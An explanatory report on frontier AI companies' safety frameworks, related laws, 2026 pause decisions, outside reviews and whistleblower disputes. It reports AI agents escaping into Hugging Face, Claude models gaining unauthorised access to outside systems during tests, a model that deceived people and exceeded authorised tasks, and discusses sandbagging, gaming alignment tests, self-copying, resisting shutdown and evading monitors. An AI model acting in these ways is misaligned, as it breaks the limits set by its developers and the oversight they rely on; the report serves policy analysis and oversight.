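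The sceptic and the concerned participant would disagree about whether to delay AI by a year. The delay might lead to at most 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The sceptic's estimate of the risk amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths, so counting only people alive today, the sceptic would not find the delay worthwhile even if it removed the danger completely. The concerned participant would find it worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 20% to 19.25%.

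Support for audits and tests is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, and it doesn't predict support for a halt. The respondents who backed a pause at "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" did not have to say which capabilities those were. A company that wants to keep a promise to pause has to choose a threshold, and people who backed the pause may disagree about what it should be.

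## Company safety frameworks and the laws that build on them

Companies that train frontier models publish *frontier safety frameworks*, policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. Each framework relies on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that the company chooses itself. When a model reaches a threshold, the framework requires specified safeguards or a halt.

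### From a danger to a decision

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main ways a Google DeepMind model could contribute to severe harm from each danger, and then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Google calls this set of abilities a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Google compares this with what those people could do without generative AI, so a model that only repeats a textbook would not reach the level.

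Google tests a new model before releasing it outside the company, and tests later versions if they are much more capable. Because a model can improve between tests, Google also sets an alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, since an attacker might do the same.

A model that reaches the critical level needs protection against theft and safeguards against misuse. Google also writes a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body reviews it and decides whether Google can release the model. Google requires the misuse safeguards only for release outside the company, so it can keep using and training the model internally without them.

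Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies these steps to Google's most powerful model. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons first describes the threats, then compares the model with the critical level and with a lower level that Google tracks as an early warning. It then covers further question sets and tests by independent outsiders. Google also considers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly, because such a model would look safe while still having dangerous abilities.

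In a separate part of the report, Google examines whether the safeguards cover the range of dangerous requests and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The final decision can fall between full release and no release. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave only limited access.

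Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for the danger that a model will help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as Covid-19.

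In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. Its policy for such models includes filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and measures against theft. In November the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the tests used for such judgements would predict a sudden jump in ability. The most direct test would be to let a team try to build a new weapon, but nobody can do that safely, so the judgement has to rest on indirect evidence.

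### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The table compares the main thresholds in the three companies' frameworks.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
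|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic training make known kinds; replaces rare experts for new kinds | High: helps novices make known kinds. Critical: helps experts make new kinds, or does the whole job itself | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm |
| Hacking | None | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe harm |
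| Automated AI research | Could replace all research staff, or makes progress twice as fast | Critical: does research better than the best people, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Makes progress "substantially" faster, or could replace any team working on AI capabilities |
| Misalignment | Has enough access and autonomy that sabotage leading to catastrophe is plausible | None | Is stealthy and aware enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control |

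The companies set very different thresholds for automated AI research. If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold. Whether it met Google's would depend on what "substantially" means in that threshold. OpenAI also has a lower threshold for AI that helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would, and AI that tripled the pace of progress would presumably have passed it.

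Anthropic sets its own threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both triple, for a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain. The doubling must also be plausibly due in large part to automated research and seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

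METR's October estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up is close to this line, but too imprecise to show which side Anthropic is on. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI has automated some parts of it.

Surprisingly, Anthropic's four thresholds do not include hacking. According to Axios, the company revealed in April that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, had found security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. A company can hold back a model for a reason its framework doesn't mention, but then it has no published rule to follow.

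Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do. The same system might be below the threshold when it answers customers' questions and above it when it helps to train its successor inside the company. In 2025 OpenAI put hiding abilities, evading safeguards, self-copying and resisting shutdown into "research" categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports. It studies these behaviours but has set no level at which they trigger safeguards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. It also objected that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

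### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a risk adequately and can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake and elects most of the board. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". A review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's governance section thin.

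Each company judges its own models. Anthropic gives people outside the leadership the most chances to object. At least 200 employees see its full risk reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and the trust can demand an outside review. The policy itself requires an outside review only when a model has passed the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public report. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms, but they can't stop a release.

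These arrangements also need staff to carry them out. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Weaker promises and more disclosure

The largest recent change came in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic gives the familiar reason that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

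Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most clearly from its own commitments when it comes to models that can automate research. It recommends that any company with such a model should be able to show that even hackers backed by leading states could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to pursue ambitious research projects on security and to keep records of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It also promises to delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors.

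The new policy also allows Anthropic to consider *marginal* risk, the risk that one company's models add to what already exists. Suppose existing models give terrorists a 5% chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack, and a similar new model would raise it to 5.2%. Its developer can truthfully say it adds only 0.2 percentage points. But every other developer can make a similar argument, which leaves nobody with a reason to reduce the 5%. Anthropic requires its board and the trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument, and promises to admit publicly when the absolute risk is high.

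In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, thinks these make the company more transparent but rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI's researchers write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

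OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025. It stopped treating persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it would release "high risk" models if they had suitable safeguards. Its previous limit had been "medium". According to Fortune (2025), it would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google also takes rivals' models into account when judging how much risk a release would add.

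Google's April 2026 revision mostly tightened its rules. It introduced the lower tracked levels, including the one for stealth, and raised the recommended security for models that could help with weapons or hacking. Google now recommends protecting these models against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends much stronger security for a model that could fully automate its research, but says the whole field would have to adopt it.

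OpenAI began to tighten its rules again after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do. This is a basic weakness of capability thresholds, because the safeguards start only after somebody recognises that a model is dangerous.

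In August OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its more capable models during training and testing. Programs watch a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. An inspector could test the 30-minute rule with a drill, which is not true of most of the ethical guidelines.

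OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The decision would then come earlier than release, which makes sense after an accident during testing. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term aim.

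### A Chinese framework

The best-known Chinese counterpart is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which develops its own models. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use, while one between the lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer must suspend development, deployment or both.

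The dangers are much the same as in the American frameworks and include deception, self-copying and uncontrolled AI research. In July 2025 the laboratory reported tests of leading Chinese and American models. None had crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

The framework is voluntary, and its red-line rule makes no exception for a developer whose rivals keep going. On paper, this makes it stricter than Anthropic's present policy. But a laboratory behind the frontier gives up less by making such a promise, and none of the models the laboratory tested came close enough to a red line to trigger the rule.

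### From promise to law

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the first international promise to write such frameworks. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, and nobody can penalise them for breaking the promise.

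Legislators have since turned parts of this into duties:

| Measure | Legal status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | None | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding and the code is voluntary | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
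| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable has allowed the European Commission to fine them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Those who sign it must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models. They must consider at least the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.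 Most leading American developers signed the code. Meta refused, but it still has to obey the Act.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places most of its duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, expressly including harm from a model that evades its developer's control. It also protects employees who report serious dangers.

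New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the bill close to California's law. The New York law still sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and it creates an office to oversee developers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal either state's law, but it creates some legal uncertainty for both.

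Both state laws mainly require companies to publish their own safety rules and follow them. Neither sets a capability threshold or requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignores its framework can now be fined, but it can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005% of that revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million.

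Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, which includes practices that no law requires. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents. This separation may limit what regulators can enforce, because a company can put only the legal minimum in the document they hold it to and keep its more ambitious promises elsewhere.

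The laws can also lead a company to do more than it would by choice. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, two of the four dangers in the EU code.

### Decisions in 2026

OpenAI's framework had its clearest effect in August. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The next day, it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the slowdown.

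Work that met the new rules continued. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards Astra would need before release.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release date over misalignment. But the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework cover what a model can do rather than what it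 tends to do, so the public has no written threshold for predicting the next such decision. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic announced three measures on 30 November. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

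The 14-day wait fills a gap in Anthropic's own policy, which gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it finds that a model already in internal use poses much greater risks. The wait gives testers some time to find problems before a model helps build its successor. It puts Anthropic at little disadvantage, because at the pace METR measured, the length of task that leading models can complete grows by about 9% in two weeks.

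The six-week training delay may gain even less time for the world as a whole. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals have not agreed to stop training. The delay could still be worth more than those few days if Anthropic uses it to fix weaknesses that would otherwise carry over into the next model.

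## How well the practices answer the concerns

Frontier companies judge their own models under rules they wrote. In 2026 outsiders began to check some of those judgements in detail. They have mostly agreed that existing models pose little risk of catastrophe, but they think the safeguards are only a small part of the reason.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", one step above the "very low" it had given in February.

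Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret. It also considers them very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed, given its experience with earlier models and its tests of these ones. If a model did misbehave, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is less sure of this in the worst case, and calls it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would contain a model with a general misalignment nobody knew about. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which can hardly count as an independent check.

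Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

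That last doubt makes the rating much weaker evidence. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model is low-risk, and the company's methods rate 95% of low-risk models as low, but also 70% of high-risk ones. A "low" rating then raises this person's confidence only to 84%. If the methods rated only 10% of high-risk models as low, the same rating would raise it to 97%.

The reason METR did accept is also temporary. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks the best models can complete would have grown roughly two and a half times between Anthropic's July cut-off and early December. As models improve, the case for safety has to rest more on alignment and safeguards, where the reviewers found the evidence weakest.

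After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's own disclosures also suggest weaknesses in its monitoring. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

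The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Before anyone knew about the incident, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on that model's potential for sabotage and agreed that the risk was very low. A single break-in during a misconfigured test was relevant evidence, though not enough to refute that conclusion, and it went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months. It was discovered during preparation for outside reviewers, which shows one benefit of outside review.

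Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access when it studied automated research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If, almost four months later, a reviewer with private data still can't tell whether the models crossed the threshold, safeguards that depend on it may start late.

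In May, METR (2026) had found simpler faults in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

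Better access will not solve all of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because it learned to game them in training. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test and reported the result honestly, but that helps little if nobody knows what the result means.

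Outside review now at least extends beyond one company. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that developers use internally.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades. The table shows the four highest-ranked companies.

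| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− overall. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

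Existential safety was the weakest area across the industry, and six of the nine companies got an F for it. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They doubted the value of methods that look for bad intentions in a model's internal workings or written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line.

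The advice for OpenAI includes removing its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group and assessing the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. The advice for Google DeepMind includes making clear which internal body, if any, can stop a release against the executives' wishes.

One objection to the grades is that the Future of Life Institute, which issues them, also campaigns on AI. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and in early 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Its grading panel includes David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can check whether the campaigners on the panel graded more harshly than the others.

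This objection applies more to the grades than to the findings behind them. Whether a company deserves a D+ or a C for existential safety depends on how much danger the grader sees, and someone with Yann LeCun's views might not grade the subject at all. But anyone can read in Anthropic's policy that the company has dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do. On misalignment, METR reached a similar view of the evidence after reading a confidential document.

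The index also relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company may be safer than it looks. The grades don't reflect the July break-ins or the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced afterwards, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

### Whether researchers can dissent from inside

Outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The company told the newspaper that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

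The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied this a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the way the company talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, as Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were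 not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

OpenAI did not say publicly what the three had shared, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Both accounts may be partly true. A company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still leave staff unsure what they may tell an evaluator, and unsure staff will probably say less than the rules allow. The timing was also bad, because Sam Altman had agreed only about three weeks earlier to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

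Employees seem fairly free to express opinions, judging by the public warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, though almost a quarter of those who signed the July statement on pacing did so anonymously. Sharing internal evidence is riskier, though reviewers need it more than opinions.

California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing some employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with the power to investigate it. The employee must have good reason to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

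The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not qualify. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among those an employee can safely report to. A general fear that the company is moving too fast probably wouldn't count as a specific danger. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but employees there also normally have to report through set channels.

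A company's behaviour can also differ from its policies. The index panel thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone from criticising the company.

### Five concerns and the practices meant to address them

| Concern | Main practices | Evidence that they work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
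| Misuse | Tests for dangerous knowledge, filters, limited access | Anthropic reports blocking possible attempts to get help with biological weapons | Filters can't protect models that anyone can download and alter |
| Loss of control | Alignment training, monitoring, sealed test environments, outside review | Jurkovic and colleagues agree that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low | They credit mainly the models' limits, and agents have reached real systems during tests |
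| Racing between developers | Conditions for pausing, proposals for a common pace | OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training in 2026 | Four companies have weakened promises to pause alone, and no agreement limits speed |
| Present social harms | Ethical principles, watermarks on AI-made content, tests for harmful output | The index panel praised Google DeepMind's watermarks | The three leading companies' capability thresholds don't cover bias, surveillance or lost jobs |
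| Concentrated power | Public reports, boards or trusts independent of management | Very little | No capability threshold covers a company or government that uses AI to seize power |

The evidence on how well the practices work is best for misuse, partly because testers can attack a filter and count how often it fails. Nobody can test as directly whether a future system would resist shutdown. The delays of 2026 show that a company racing its competitors will sometimes accept a disadvantage, but the delays lasted only weeks and its competitors did not have to match them.

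The gap between concern and practice is widest for concentrated power. The experts in the MIT and University of Queensland study and the safety leaders polled in February both ranked the danger highly. Disclosure rules help a little, because it is harder to misuse a model that outsiders know about. But the index panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually dropped their bans on military uses, and it saw this as a growing source of harm.

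### How each side judges the practices

People who want a halt call the practices inadequate. Yudkowsky and colleagues stress in their account of the past year that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, about two months before the company told the public. Krueger called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

The reviews support this view of current practices. METR could not find adequate evidence that Anthropic's models were aligned, and the index panel gave no company higher than a D+ for existential safety. But the case for a halt also depends on the claim that the practices can't improve before models become dangerous. The reviews don't establish that, and METR repeatedly judged the risk from the models it examined to be low or very low.

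Those who want to keep building think the practices can improve. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange in which Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record against the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had pointed to the company's weakened pause commitments and to a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei said the company needed this flexibility, though he accepted that it could have handled some other matters better. He also listed steps it had taken for safety to its own disadvantage, including supporting SB 53, using strict biological filters and delaying the release of Mythos.

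There is evidence that the practices are improving. Outside review has exposed faulty reasoning and led to the discovery of an incident, and OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their precautions after July. But practices have to improve faster than the models do, and Anthropic itself rated the risk from misalignment higher in July than in February. If reviewers concluded that a much more capable model was safe because its safeguards would hold, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's position, but METR's October review came close to the opposite conclusion.

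Critics such as Timnit Gebru, who focus on present harms, say the practices address the wrong risks. They are right that companies designed the safety frameworks for catastrophes. METR's reviews don't show whether that emphasis is mistaken, because METR looked only at catastrophic risks. The index has nine indicators for current harms, and most companies scored higher on these than on existential safety. That is weak evidence that companies neglect extinction risk more than everyday harms, since a good grade for a chatbot's behaviour shows little about how police or employers use AI.
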